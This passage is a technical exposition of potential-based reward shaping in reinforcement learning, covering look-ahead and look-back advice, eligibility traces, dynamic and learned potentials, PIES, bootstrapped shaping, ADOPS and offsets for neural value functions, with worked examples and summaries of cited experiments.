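Sarsa can pass the delayed bonus back to the step that earned it, but only slowly. A bonus of 1.25 changes the entry for the following action by 0.02 × 1.25 = 0.025. The next time the agent makes the good step and follows it with the same action, this change contributes 0.02 × 0.025 = 0.0005 to the good step's entry.

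Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem either, because one-step Sarsa again averages over the ways of arriving in each cell. Consider a long corridor in which every move succeeds and earns a reward of −1, with the potential equal to minus the distance to the goal. An agent that moves forward 95 per cent of the time usually enters a cell from farther away, so its look-back reward in each cell averages 0.9, whichever way it goes next. This cancels most of the penalty for each step, and therefore most of the penalty for going the wrong way. Far from both ends of the corridor, the learned gap between moving forward and moving back shrinks from 2.2 to 0.2. The gap gets smaller as the agent's policy improves, and would be zero for an agent that always moved forward.

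Advice on actions has the opposite effect. If moving forward has a potential of 1 and moving back has a potential of 0, the bonus reaches the right entry immediately. After a preferred move, another preferred move earns −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, while a move back earns −1 + 0 − 1 = −2. As in the example with the mistaken recommendation, one-step Sarsa doesn't fully cancel the bonus later, but here the advice is correct, so the error helps the agent by widening the learned gap from 2.2 to 3.2.

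The results for all three kinds of advice are easiest to compare in this corridor. The last column gives the gap that one-step Sarsa learns between the right and the wrong move:

| Advice on | Look-ahead: effective starting table | Look-back: learned gap (2.2 without advice) |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Right level, actions tied | 0.2 |
| Actions | Right order, level too high | 3.2 |
| Both | Close to the optimal Q-values | 1.2 |

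A designer who can estimate how far each state is from the goal should therefore prefer look-ahead advice, or write the estimates into the table. Look-back advice suits a designer who knows which action is good but not how much return to expect from it. Even then, the table starts without any preference, so the agent has to try some actions before the advice can affect its choices, whereas look-ahead advice with the biased greedy policy guides the first move.

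### Mountain car and eligibility traces

Wiewiora and colleagues also tested advice in Mountain Car. Over 20 runs, advice cut the learning time in early training by 75 per cent. It also lowered the best value of the eligibility trace parameter λ from 0.9 to 0.2.

Without advice, the agent learns little until the car reaches the top, and it then has to credit actions from many steps earlier. Ignoring discounting, a trace with λ = 0.9 keeps 12 per cent of its strength after 20 steps, while one with λ = 0.2 keeps only 4 per cent after two. Advice gives the agent immediate feedback on each action, so it depends less on long traces, which also spread random variation in later rewards over earlier actions.

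In look-back form, long traces also weaken the advice itself. An action with potential Φ₀ earns this amount at once. On the next step, the agent receives −Φ₀/γ, and the trace passes a fraction γλ of it back to the same entry, which removes λΦ₀. Including the potentials of the actions that follow, the advice credits the entry with

(1 − λ)[Φ₀ + γλΦ₁ + (γλ)²Φ₂ + …]

apart from the deduction for the previous pair, which is the same for every action in the state. With λ = 0.2, the action keeps 80 per cent of its own potential. With λ = 0.9 it keeps 10 per cent, and most of the rest of the credit depends on what the agent does later. At λ = 1 the advice has no effect except through the deduction.

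The best λ therefore depends on the kind of advice and how good it is. Short traces keep advice on actions strong even when it is mistaken, as the example with left in B showed. Advice on values needs long traces, because they carry the late bonus back to the step that earned it. In the corridor, raising λ from 0 to 0.9 widens the learned gap from 0.2 to 2.0, close to the 2.2 the agent would learn without advice.

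Look-ahead advice doesn't lose strength in this way because, like a state potential, it is equivalent to changing the initial values for any λ. Short traces may still work well with it if the potential is accurate, since a learner with nearly correct values for the next state needs distant rewards less.

### A later comparison

*RUDDER* compared several forms of shaping in a grid task that is hard for Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning with eligibility traces. If the agent moves up and then right on its first two moves, it receives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end of the episode. Any other first two moves earn 50 immediately and nothing later. After the second move, the agent's actions have no effect. The agents stored their values in tables, used λ = 0.9 and took a random action 20% of the time.

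The potentials came from a neural network trained to predict returns, in three versions. For each form of advice and each delay (the length of the episode in steps), the table shows the average number of episodes that agents needed to reach 90 per cent of the best return, using whichever version worked best.

| Learner | Delay 6 | Delay 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ), no advice | 8,682 | 48,158 |
| Sarsa(λ), look-back advice | 4,036 | 10,982 |
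| Q-learning with traces, no advice | 14,720 | 44,017 |
| Q-learning with traces, look-ahead advice | 12,623 | 43,089 |
| Q-learning with traces, state potential | 11,397 | 37,033 |

Because the look-back and look-ahead agents used different algorithms, it is fairest to compare each method with its own baseline. Look-back advice cut the number of episodes by 54 per cent at the shorter delay and 77 per cent at the longer one, while look-ahead advice cut it by 14 and 2 per cent respectively.

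The small gain from look-ahead advice is hard to interpret. Look-ahead advice can backfire unless the agent adds the potential back when it chooses an action, and *RUDDER* describes all the agents as ε-greedy without mentioning this step.

The task also favoured look-back advice. To keep the rewards Markov, the state included the time and any reward still to come. The agent could therefore reach the state after the correct opening in only one way, so the deduction for the second move applied to entries that no other opening shared. The averaging that misled Sarsa in state A could not obscure the deduction here.

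Even the look-back agents learned much more slowly than agents using *RUDDER*'s own method, which needed about 1,000 to 1,200 episodes at these delays. That method moves the delayed reward to the actions that caused it, whereas advice leaves the reward at the end of the episode, so a TD learner still has to propagate it back step by step.

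## Potentials that change during learning

A potential fixed before training can't reflect anything learned later, such as advice a trainer revises after watching the agent or a map the agent builds as it explores. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) improves the potential throughout training with a model that handles both images and text. It relies on *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012), which proved that a state potential can change during learning without changing which policies are optimal. The 2012 paper also showed that shaping with a changing potential is no longer equivalent to changing the initial Q-values.

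### Invariance without an equivalent table

Let Φ(s, t) be the potential of state s at time t. If the agent arrives in s at time t and in the next state s′ at time t′, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

The program looks up each state's potential once, when the agent arrives. It uses that number in the reward for entering the state and again in the deduction for leaving it, so the two still cancel after discounting, however the potential changes in between. What remains is the potential of the state from which the sum starts:

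Q∗_shaped(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s, t)

The subtracted term now varies over time, but at any moment it is the same for all actions in a state, so subtracting it doesn't change their ranking.

When the agent leaves a state, the program must deduct the potential that state had when the agent entered it, even if the potential has since changed. In the A-B-G example, suppose the agent enters B when Φ(B) is 1, and the designer lowers it to 0.2 before the agent leaves. The deduction must still be 1. If the program looked up the potential again and deducted only 0.2, the agent would gain 0.8 from the visit and could learn to time its visits to collect such gains.

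Learners that store and reuse old transitions need similar care, as Bahrpeyma explains. If the program keeps the old deduction but recomputes the potential of the next state, the terms no longer cancel. If it recomputes both with the current potential, each transition carries an ordinary shaping reward for a fixed potential. This is safe at any given moment, but each revision of the potential slightly changes the learner's problem.

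As an earlier example showed, the equivalence to starting values fails as soon as a potential changes. When the designer lowered Φ(A) from 0.9 to 0.5, the TD errors for turning back in B were −0.55 for the shaped learner and −0.19 for the initialized one. With a learning rate of 0.5, their entries for left in B become −0.275 and 0.905, which differ by 1.18. Their entries for right still differ by 1. In general, Devlin and Kudenko found that after the first such update the two entries for the chosen action differ by

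Φ(s, t₀) + αγ[Φ(s′, t₀) − Φ(s′, t′)]

where t₀ is the time before learning began. The entries for the other actions in s still differ by Φ(s, t₀). If the extra term is large enough, the two learners rank the actions differently.

This calculation rules out only the table that starts at the original potential. Devlin and Kudenko argue that no other starting table can work either, because the changes in potential need not be known in advance. Even if they were known, no starting table would work. Suppose the shaped learner's table is all zeros and the agent goes left in A twice, staying there both times without any task reward. Let A's potential be 0 at the start, 0 after the first move and 1 after the second. The TD errors are then 0 and 0.9. If a learner without shaping also had a first error of 0, its table would not change, so its second error would also be 0, whatever its starting values.

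Resetting the table whenever the potential changes doesn't restore the equivalence, since the agent would lose everything it had learned.

### Potentials that never settle

Before 2012, some researchers assumed that a potential had to converge before the agent's policy could. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze with potentials that never converged. The shortest route took 41 steps, each step gave a reward of −1, and the goal gave 100. Some agents received a potential drawn at random between 0 and 50 every time they entered a state. For others, the upper limit was their distance to the goal, which favoured states farther away. All the agents used ε-greedy Q-learning, with ε falling from 0.4 to zero over the first 500 episodes.

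Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, the agents learned the 41-step route with either potential, but more slowly than without shaping. The potential drawn between 0 and 50 slowed learning the most. The other potential favoured moving away from the goal, which was the right direction in parts of the maze.

These potentials never converged, but their averages did. In the first case every state had an average potential of 25, so without discounting the average shaping reward between two ordinary states was zero. The agent was learning the original task with a lot of noise, since each shaping reward could be anywhere between −50 and 50. In the second case the average potential was half the distance to the goal, so the agent received a fixed, misleading potential plus noise. The experiment shows that a Q-learner can learn despite noisy potentials, but it doesn't test a potential that depends on what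 the agent has just done.

Look-back advice uses a changing potential, because a state's potential depends on the state-action pair that preceded it. The theorem covers this case, and the advice leaves the ranking of the returns unchanged. However, in the previous section, a wrong recommendation kept one-step Sarsa switching between two actions. Devlin and Kudenko's claim that agents with dynamic shaping will converge to the optimal policy under the standard conditions is therefore too strong. Their proof compares returns, but a table with one entry per state-action pair averages over the different potentials that the same state can have.

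They also returned to the coordination game, this time with a payoff of 5 for the safe branch. Without shaping, fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs learned to match on the risky branch. Pairs with random potentials learned to match there more often, because the potentials changed how the pairs explored. As with fixed potentials, shaping created no new equilibrium. No pair settled on a mismatch, even when the mismatch state's potential was always between 35 and 50 and all others were at most 15.

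### Learning a potential from advice

Harutyunyan and colleagues used changing potentials to let an expert write advice as a plain reward. The expert might give 1 for every recommended action and 0 for all others, for example. Call this reward R†. Adding it directly can make an agent go round in circles, so they looked for a state-action potential whose look-ahead reward would equal it:

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a)

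Moving the terms around gives

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

This has the form of a Bellman equation for a task whose reward is −R†. The agent can therefore learn the potential in the same way as it learns Q-values, with a second table and the update

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[ −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) ]

where β is the second table's learning rate. For instance, if the agent earns an advice reward of 1 at every step forever and γ is 0.9, the potential settles at −10. The shaping reward is then 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, as intended. When outcomes are random, a single shaping reward can be higher or lower than the expert's reward, but the average is right.

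The average is right only once the potential has settled, so the table for the potential has to learn faster than the table of Q-values. In the 20×20 gridworld where a plain bonus had led agents to move in a cycle, the potential's learning rate, β, was 0.1, while the learning rate for the Q-values started at 0.05 and decreased. Over 100 episodes, agents with the learned potential reached the goal sooner than agents without advice.

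In the cart and pole task, the advice was a reward of 0.1 for pushing in the direction the pole leaned. Harutyunyan and colleagues compared the learned potential with the plain reward and with a fixed potential based on the pole's angle. The table gives the average number of steps per episode, out of a maximum of 10,000, first with each method's best discount factor and then with γ = 0.8 for every method.

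| Agents | Best γ for the method | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 3,122 (γ = 0.8) | 3,122 |
| Advice as a plain reward | 6,821 (γ = 0.99) | 3,405 |
| Fixed potential from the angle | 8,292 (γ = 0.99) | 2,118 |
| Learned potential | 9,181 (γ = 0.4) | 5,228 |

The learned potential did best in both columns. But its best discount factor was 0.4, which makes a fall ten steps away count for about a ten-thousandth of an immediate one. An agent that discounts later falls this heavily is very unlikely to have learned to balance the pole for thousands of steps from the task's penalty alone. It was probably just following the advice, which happened to be good. Neither experiment included bad advice, so they could not show whether the agent would eventually overcome it.

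### The initial potential and the current one

With fixed look-ahead advice, the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that with a learned potential, the agent has to add back only the initial value, Φ₀(s, a). If the second table started at zero, there would be nothing to add, and the agent could choose by its Q-values alone.

Behboudian and colleagues, who included Harutyunyan, showed that this is wrong. The sum of shaping rewards leaves behind the potential of the pair from which it starts. Only the very first pair of the whole training run starts at time 0. For a pair that the agent visits at time t, the remainder is the potential at that time:

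Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a)

The agent therefore has to choose the action with the highest Q + Φₜ. Choosing by Q alone would be harmless with a state potential, but a state-action potential can change the ranking of the actions, whatever its initial values were.

Once the learned potential has converged, −Φ(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of advice rewards from taking action a in state s. An agent that chooses actions by its shaped Q-values alone then maximizes the task reward plus the advice reward, just as it would if it received the advice as a bonus. The advice can therefore change which policy the agent learns, which the method was meant to prevent.

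This can happen even with sensible advice, as in the 20×20 gridworld. Suppose the agent is directly above the goal, the goal gives 1, each move right or down earns an advice reward of 1, and γ is 0.99. Moving down into the goal earns 2 in total. Moving up first earns nothing, but the agent can then move down twice, earning 1 and then 2, for a discounted return of 0.99 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.95. The agent therefore has reason to postpone reaching the goal. The agents in the experiment still reached it quickly, possibly because 100 episodes were too few for the potential to settle.

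Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the failure in a 2×2 grid. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, γ was 0.3, and a bad expert gave a reward of 1 for moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, Sarsa agents without advice learned the shortest route, but agents using the 2015 method did not. Raising the initial exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5 didn't help. The agents could earn more by avoiding the goal. Entering it from a neighboring cell is worth 1, but moving away and back forever earns 1 from the expert every second step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10.

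### Why the corrected method learns slowly

Agents that added the correct term Φₜ to the Q-values found the shortest route despite the bad expert. But when a good expert rewarded moves towards the goal, these agents learned more slowly than agents without advice.

Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to the delay between shaping and correction. Positive advice makes the potential more and more negative. When the agent chooses an action, it adds the latest, most negative potential to Q-values that reflect earlier shaping rewards, which were based on less negative potentials. The recommended action therefore looks worse than it should.

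The effect is easiest to see in the sum the agent uses to choose its actions, P = Q + Φ. Adding the updates of the two tables gives, apart from immediate repetitions of the same pair,

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α[ r + γP(s′, a′) − P(s, a) ] + β[ −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) ]

The first bracket is the TD error of a Sarsa learner without advice, and the second is the TD error of the potential. If β is zero, the potential stays fixed and the second term disappears, which gives the equivalence between look-ahead advice and initial Q-values. If the potential is still being learned, each update also changes P in proportion to the error in the potential. At first this error is −R†, so the agent lowers its estimates for exactly the actions the expert recommends.

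In this example, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the rates that worked best for the corrected method with good advice. Both tables start at zero, and the values of the next pair stay at zero. After the agent first tries a recommended action, with an advice reward of 1, the action's Q-value is still 0 but its potential is −0.1. Their sum is −0.1, lower than the 0 for an action the agent has never tried. After a second try, the Q-value is 0.02 and the potential is −0.19, so the sum falls to −0.17.

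Once the potential has settled, the second bracket averages zero and the agent learns as if it had no advice. The advice influences the agent only while the potential is changing, and in the wrong direction. By the same reasoning, bad advice should help the corrected learner at first.

### A bias that fades

Behboudian and colleagues then proposed policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the task's rewards alone. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward and the potential from the negated advice, as before, and chooses the action with the highest

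Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Since −Φ is the expected advice reward, the agent considers where an action will lead as well as whether the expert recommends it. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. After that, the agent learns by ordinary Sarsa, so the advice has no lasting effect if enough training remains for the agent to converge.

In the 2×2 grid, PIES agents found the shortest route with either expert and learned somewhat faster than unadvised agents when the expert was good. They also learned faster with good advice in the 20×20 grid and in a version of the cart and pole task. Bad advice was tested only in the 2×2 grid.

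C, which sets the speed of the decay, was tuned separately for each expert. The best value was 5 with the bad expert and 50 with the good one, which were the lowest and highest values tried. So the bad advice faded after about five episodes, while the good advice lasted ten times as long. A designer who already knew the advice was bad could simply discard it. The results show that a suitable C exists for each expert, but not that one value works well for both. In the larger tasks the best values were 100 and 200, so the best C also depends on how long the agent needs to learn.

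### The agent's own estimate as the potential

Ng and colleagues had suggested potentials close to the optimal return, which the designer usually doesn't know. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's current estimate of it instead:

Φ(s) = η maxₐ Q(s, a)

The number η sets the strength of the shaping. This potential needs no advice and no second table, and it changes whenever the highest Q-value in a state changes.

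The learner no longer ends up with the optimal Q-values of the original task. If learning converges, the highest Q-value in each state is the optimal return divided by 1 + η, and the potential is η/(1 + η) times the optimal return. (The printed theorem omits the η in the numerator, but the proof includes it.) With η = 1, for example, each is half of the optimal return. In state B, the Q-value for right settles at 0.5 instead of 1, and the Q-value for left at 0.31 instead of 0.81. The gap is still 0.19, so the agent makes the same choice.

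No fixed potential produces the same updates. Adamczyk and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Such a potential would have to match the earlier value estimates at one update and the later estimates at the next, which is impossible while the estimates are changing.

The step from B to G gives an example, with η = 1, a learning rate of 0.5 and a table of zeros. The first time the agent enters G, the potential of B is zero, so the TD error is 1, and the entry and the potential of B both rise to 0.5. The second time, the TD error is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A fixed potential can't produce both errors, because a first error of 1 requires Φ(B) to be zero, which makes the second error 0.5. Changing the starting table of a learner without shaping doesn't work either, because a first error of 1 requires this entry to start at zero, and the second error is again 0.5.

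The theorem of Devlin and Kudenko does not settle whether this learner converges. Bahrpeyma points out that when a potential depends on the learner's own estimates, the shaped process is Markov only if its state includes those estimates, and that invariance in the original task doesn't follow automatically. Adamczyk and colleagues therefore give a separate proof for tables. It considers an update that replaces each entry with its full target and shows that the largest difference between any two tables shrinks by at least the factor |η| + γ|1 + η| each time. This factor is below 1 if

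−1 < η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

For γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005.

### Forty Atari games

Adamczyk and colleagues tested the method on 40 Atari games with a deep Q-network and γ = 0.99. They ran each game five times without shaping and five times with each of six values of η between 0.5 and 10. The best value overall was about 2, roughly 400 times the proven limit. The median score across the games rose from 45 to 60 per cent of human performance. Nearly all of the proven range at this discount factor is negative, and negative values did worse than even η = 10.

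The proof's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so values above the limit may still work. In a 7×7 gridworld with a tabular learner and γ = 0.8, the limit is 0.11, but learning was fastest at about three times that value, taking roughly 20 per cent fewer updates than without shaping.

The size of the updates may explain much of the remaining gap. Consider a learner that keeps one value per state, with η times that value as the potential. Its update is

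V(s) ← V(s) + α[ r + γηV(s′) − ηV(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

which can be rearranged as

V(s) ← V(s) + α(1 + η)[ r/(1 + η) + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

As Adamczyk and colleagues note, this is ordinary TD learning with the learning rate multiplied by 1 + η and the rewards divided by 1 + η. With α = 0.1 and η = 2, the learner behaves like one with a learning rate of 0.3 and a third of the reward. The update in the convergence proof corresponds to α = 1, so η = 2 would give an effective rate of 3, and each update would overshoot its target. Learners with a smaller α can use a larger η before their updates overshoot.

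This exact match doesn't hold for a Q-learner with several actions, because the gaps between its action values keep their original size while the overall level of the values shrinks. But the match suggests that some of the gain in the Atari games could come from faster updates. All the agents had the same learning rate, 0.0001, so an unshaped agent with a higher rate would have been a useful comparison.

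The results for individual games also overstate the benefit of shaping. With shaping, scores improved by more than 10 per cent in 21 games and by more than 100 per cent in 5, and fell in 6. For each game, these figures use whichever of the six values of η did best. With only five runs per value, the best of six averages would often beat the baseline even if shaping had no effect.

### Bonuses that depend on the action

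All the potential-based methods described so far either restrict the form of the extra reward so that its total cannot favour the wrong action, or correct for that total when the agent chooses an action. Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), by Forbes and colleagues, lets the total differ between actions and adjusts the extra reward only if it would change which actions are best.

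The method is meant for exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states but can change the optimal policy. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, agents with a novelty bonus learned to seek out danger, a behavior known as "dancing with skulls".

The agent estimates future task rewards and future bonuses separately. For each action, the method compares the action with the agent's current policy by task reward alone. If the action is worse but the bonus would make it at least as good overall, the method lowers the bonus until the action is slightly worse overall. If the action is at least as good but the bonus would make it worse overall, the method raises the bonus until the action is as good as the policy overall. Otherwise, the bonus stays the same.

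For example, suppose the current policy is worth 5 in task rewards and 2 in bonuses, 7 in total:

| Action | Task reward | Bonus before correction | Total | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 | 8 | Lower the bonus by slightly more than 1 |
| Second | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 | Raise the bonus by 0.5 |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 5 | None |

All the values in the table include future rewards. The first and third actions are both worth 4 in the original task, but the correction leaves the third with a smaller total bonus than the first. A potential that depends only on the state could not give the two actions different total bonuses.

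This is consistent with the result of Ng and colleagues that only potentials are safe in general, because their result concerns bonuses chosen without knowledge of the task, while ADOPS uses what the agent has learned about task rewards. Before the agent has found any task rewards, its estimates of them, if accurate, are zero for every action. No action then counts as worse than another, so ADOPS does not cut the bonus, and the agent is free to explore.

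The proof of optimality assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that training never ends with a policy the agent would abandon after trying a different action in a single state. Early in training the estimates are poor, and an error could lead the method to reduce the bonus for a good action. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested ADOPES, a variant that phases in the correction.

They compared the methods in Montezuma's Revenge, a game where an agent needs a long series of correct moves to earn any points. The baseline was the uncorrected novelty bonus.

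Potential-based corrections did poorly. One version, from *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, subtracts all the bonuses at the end of the episode, and its agents never scored. To cancel a bonus after discounting, the deduction has to grow with the delay. With γ = 0.99, a bonus from the first step of a 1,000-step episode would require a final deduction about 23,000 times as large. Shorter delays worked better. A one-step delay, as in look-back advice, worked best, but agents trained with it still scored less than the baseline.

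A version of PIES that faded out the bonus itself scored well at first, but its scores dropped as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and they never recovered. The agents in this game apparently still needed the bonus when PIES had to remove it.

All three tested versions of ADOPS scored significantly higher than PIES over 20 runs per method. The evidence that they improve on the uncorrected bonus is weaker. Only ADOPES with the full bonus was significantly better than the baseline (p = 0.038). This is modest support, since three versions were compared in one game.

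## Linear and neural value functions

In tasks with continuous states or a very large number of states, a function f(s, a; θ) replaces the table and computes all the Q-values from one shared list of weights, θ. A linear function multiplies each feature of the state and action, such as a car's speed, by a weight and adds up the results. A neural network passes the features through several layers of weights with nonlinear steps in between.

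Wiewiora left this case to future research. Bahrpeyma still advises against asserting the equivalence for nonlinear functions without qualification. However, the equivalence holds exactly if the designer adds the potential to the function's output instead of trying to encode it in the weights.

### A fixed offset

After each experience, the learner computes the TD error δ and changes all the weights at once:

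θ ← θ + αδ∇f(s, a; θ)

The gradient ∇f lists how strongly the output f(s, a) depends on each weight. For a linear function, it is the list of features. A table is the special case where the gradient is 1 for the visited entry and 0 for all others.

Take two learners with the same function f and the same starting weights. The first trains f on shaped rewards. The second estimates each Q-value as f(s, a; θ) + Φ(s) and trains on the task's own rewards. Here Φ is a fixed offset, a known function that training never changes. Their TD errors are

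δ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ f(s′, a′; θ) − f(s, a; θ)

δ′ = r + γ maxₐ′ [f(s′, a′; θ) + Φ(s′)] − f(s, a; θ) − Φ(s)

As in the proof for tables, Φ(s′) can move outside the maximum, so the errors are equal. The gradients are also equal because Φ contains no trainable weights. Both learners therefore make the same change to θ, and by induction their weights stay identical as long as they share experiences. Their Q-values in any state s differ by Φ(s), so an advantage-based policy gives both the same action probabilities. The proof holds for any f, linear or a network of any size, even one that cannot represent Φ.

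Deep Q-networks add to this update a replay memory, from which they sample past transitions at random for training, and a target network, which computes targets with an older copy of the weights, θ⁻. Neither affects the result if both learners draw the same samples and copy their weights at the same times. The second learner's target is then r + γ maxₐ′ [f(s′, a′; θ⁻) + Φ(s′)], and the same cancellation follows. Gradient clipping, adaptive step sizes and replay schemes that favour large errors don't affect the result either, since both learners have the same errors and gradients. With multi-step returns, the discounted shaping rewards over n steps sum to γⁿΦ(sₜ₊ₙ) − Φ(sₜ), and the offset adds the same amount to the second learner's error.

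*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) trains a deep Q-network with two hidden layers of 128 units on potential-based rewards, because only 4 of the 25 cells in its task ever affect the reward. The same network with the potential added to its output would learn the same weights from the original rewards.

For a potential over state-action pairs, the offset is Φ(s, a). The learner takes the maximum of f + Φ and chooses actions by this sum, so it is equivalent to a learner that uses look-ahead advice and the biased greedy policy. In a related remark in 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan described the potential as an extra feature whose weight stays at 1. If that weight could change, the learner could shrink a bad potential, but its updates would no longer match those of a shaped learner.

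### Fitting the weights before training

To initialize a network, the designer usually trains f to output the potential, or copies the weights from a network that has learned a similar task. Reinforcement learning then changes these weights. This is equivalent to using a fixed offset only under narrow conditions.

A linear function meets the condition if some choice of weights reproduces Φ(s) exactly for every action in every state. Adding these weights to the starting weights then has the same effect as the offset, because the gradient of a linear function doesn't depend on its weights. A table always meets the condition.

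A neural network can behave differently even if it fits the potential perfectly, because its gradient depends on its current weights. For example, suppose a network has two weights, u and v, and outputs u × v, and the potential is 2. The offset learner starts with u = 1 and v = 0, so its estimate is 0 + 2 = 2. A pretrained learner with u = 1 and v = 2 also starts at 2. If both have a TD error of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the offset learner changes v to 0.1 and its estimate becomes 2.1. The pretrained learner changes u to 1.2 and v to 2.1, so its estimate becomes 2.52, a change about five times as large.

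### Two states with one shared weight

If f can't represent the potential, the learners differ from the start. In the A-B-G example, suppose f has one weight for going right and one for going left, and uses the same two weights in A and B. The potentials are again 0.9 for A and 1 for B. An offset learner with both weights at zero starts with these values. A pretrained learner has to give both states the same value, and the closest fit is 0.95.

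Both learners go through the same run as before, with a learning rate of 0.5. They move from A to B and back twice, then through B to the goal. The table shows their Q-values in B.

| After | Offset learner: right, left | Pretrained learner: right, left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Step 1, A to B | 1, 1 | 0.90, 0.95 |
| Step 2, B to A | 1, 0.91 | 0.90, 0.90 |
| Step 6, B to G | 1, 0.86 | 0.91, 0.86 |

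The pretrained learner's first move is correct, but the resulting update lowers the value of going right in both states, so a greedy agent would turn back on reaching B. The offset learner has no error on this move. Sharing weights helps in this case, because when the offset learner does turn back in B, the update also lowers the value of going left in A before it has tried that move there.

A tabular learner can always correct for a misleading potential used as an offset, but a restricted function may not be able to. If the designer sets Φ(B) to 0.2 instead of 1, f would need to output 0 for going right in A and 0.8 for going right in B to cancel the mistake, but it cannot produce both outputs with one shared weight. The next table gives the weights at which an ε-greedy Q-learner settles with ε = 0.1 and a very small learning rate.

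| Shaping reward or offset | Weight for right | Weight for left | Average moves from A to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.81 | 2.2 |
| Φ(A) = 0.9, Φ(B) = 1 | 0 | −0.14 | 2.2 |
| Φ(A) = 0.9, Φ(B) = 0.2 | −1.13 | −0.57 | 420 |

With the misleading potential, the agent learns to go left and reaches the goal only through random actions. Ng and colleagues proved that the shaped task has the same optimal policy as the original, but this learner no longer finds it. Without shaping, the same two weights are enough to learn the shortest route. If the misleading potential were used only to fit the initial weights, both actions would start at 0.55 and the learner would end up with the result in the first row, because nothing holds the weights near their starting values.

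*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* therefore overstates the 1999 theorem when it concludes that shaping cannot introduce a new conflict with the intended goal. The theorem rules this out for optimal policies but not for policies learned with a restricted value function. A network with 128 units per layer is probably large enough for a 25-cell grid, so the difference may not matter there.

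How much damage a bad offset can do depends on how well f fits its targets. Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues (2022), in *Boosted Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound for learners that repeatedly refit f to updated targets. Suppose that f can fit any target function with an error of at most λ times that function's size, and that each exact update shrinks the distance between any two sets of Q-values by at least a factor L. If L(1 + λ) is below 1, the learner's final distance from the optimal Q-values is at most

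λ / (1 − L(1 + λ))

times the distance at which the offset started. A table has λ = 0, so the error disappears. With L = 0.9, a fitting error of 1 per cent leaves up to 11 per cent of the original distance, and a fitting error of 5 per cent leaves up to 91 per cent. These are upper limits, but they show why an accurate offset matters more when f is restricted.

### A potential finer than the features

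Wiewiora and colleagues warned in 2003 that look-ahead advice acts like noise if the potential distinguishes between states that the learner's representation treats as the same. In the example, the shaped reward for going right under the misleading potential is −0.72 in A and 0.8 in B. If the representation doesn't distinguish A from B, the reward for going right appears to vary at random between these two values.

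A finer potential can also reduce this apparent noise. Without shaping, going right earns 0 in A and 1 in B, while with the accurate potential it earns 0 in both. The function has to learn only the difference Q∗ − Φ, which is simpler than Q∗ if the fine detail in the potential matches real differences in return. The warning matters most for detail that doesn't match such differences, such as the steps in a potential that a designer has rounded to whole numbers.

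For the same reason, sudden jumps in the potential can be hard for a network to fit. In the cleaning gridworld, the designers chose a potential that stays continuous when the agent switches from picking something up to delivering it, so that completing a delivery doesn't cause an artificial jump.

### What breaks the identity in practice

The derivation assumes that both learners receive the task reward in the same form, and common changes to rewards violate this assumption. Agents for Atari games often clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1. If the program clips after adding the shaping reward, the shaping rewards may no longer cancel. Suppose four states have the potentials 0, 1, 2 and 3, with no discounting. An agent that climbs one level at a time earns 1 for each of three steps. If it then falls from the top to the bottom in one move, it should lose 3, but clipping reduces the loss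 to 1. The agent therefore gains 2 per round trip and can repeat the trip indefinitely. An offset learner doesn't have this problem because it clips only the task reward.

Normalization causes a subtler difference. Many programs divide each reward by σ, a running estimate of the rewards' standard deviation. This also divides the potential by σ, so the potential changes whenever the estimate does. Bahrpeyma notes that normalizing the combined reward can alter the relative scale of its two parts and suggests monitoring them separately. Subtracting a running average as well causes the same problem at terminal states as the constant reward shifts described earlier.

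In the offset version, a programmer might add the potential to the current network's output but forget to add it to the target network's. The learner then behaves as if the task had subtracted γΦ(s′) from every reward, which penalizes the agent for reaching promising states. The offset also has to stay fixed, so the identity doesn't cover a potential that changes with the learner's own estimates, as in bootstrapped shaping. The discount factors must still match, and the potential must still be zero at terminal states.

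It is still easy to add an offset to most networks, while Müller and Kudenko note that setting a network's initial values to a desired level is not always trivial.

### Reusing values from an earlier task

Most experiments on the difference between offsets and starting weights come from transfer learning, where an agent uses what it learned in one task to learn another. Taylor's *Autonomous Inter-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2008) distinguishes Value Function Transfer from Q-Value Reuse. Value Function Transfer requires the old and new learners to represent their values in the same way. Q-Value Reuse keeps using the old function directly, so the new learner can have a different kind of function. *Learning Curriculum Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) similarly describes two separate methods: copying the old parameters into the new learner, and using the old Q-values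 as a shaping potential. If the values were stored in a table, these two methods would be equivalent, given the right rule for choosing actions.

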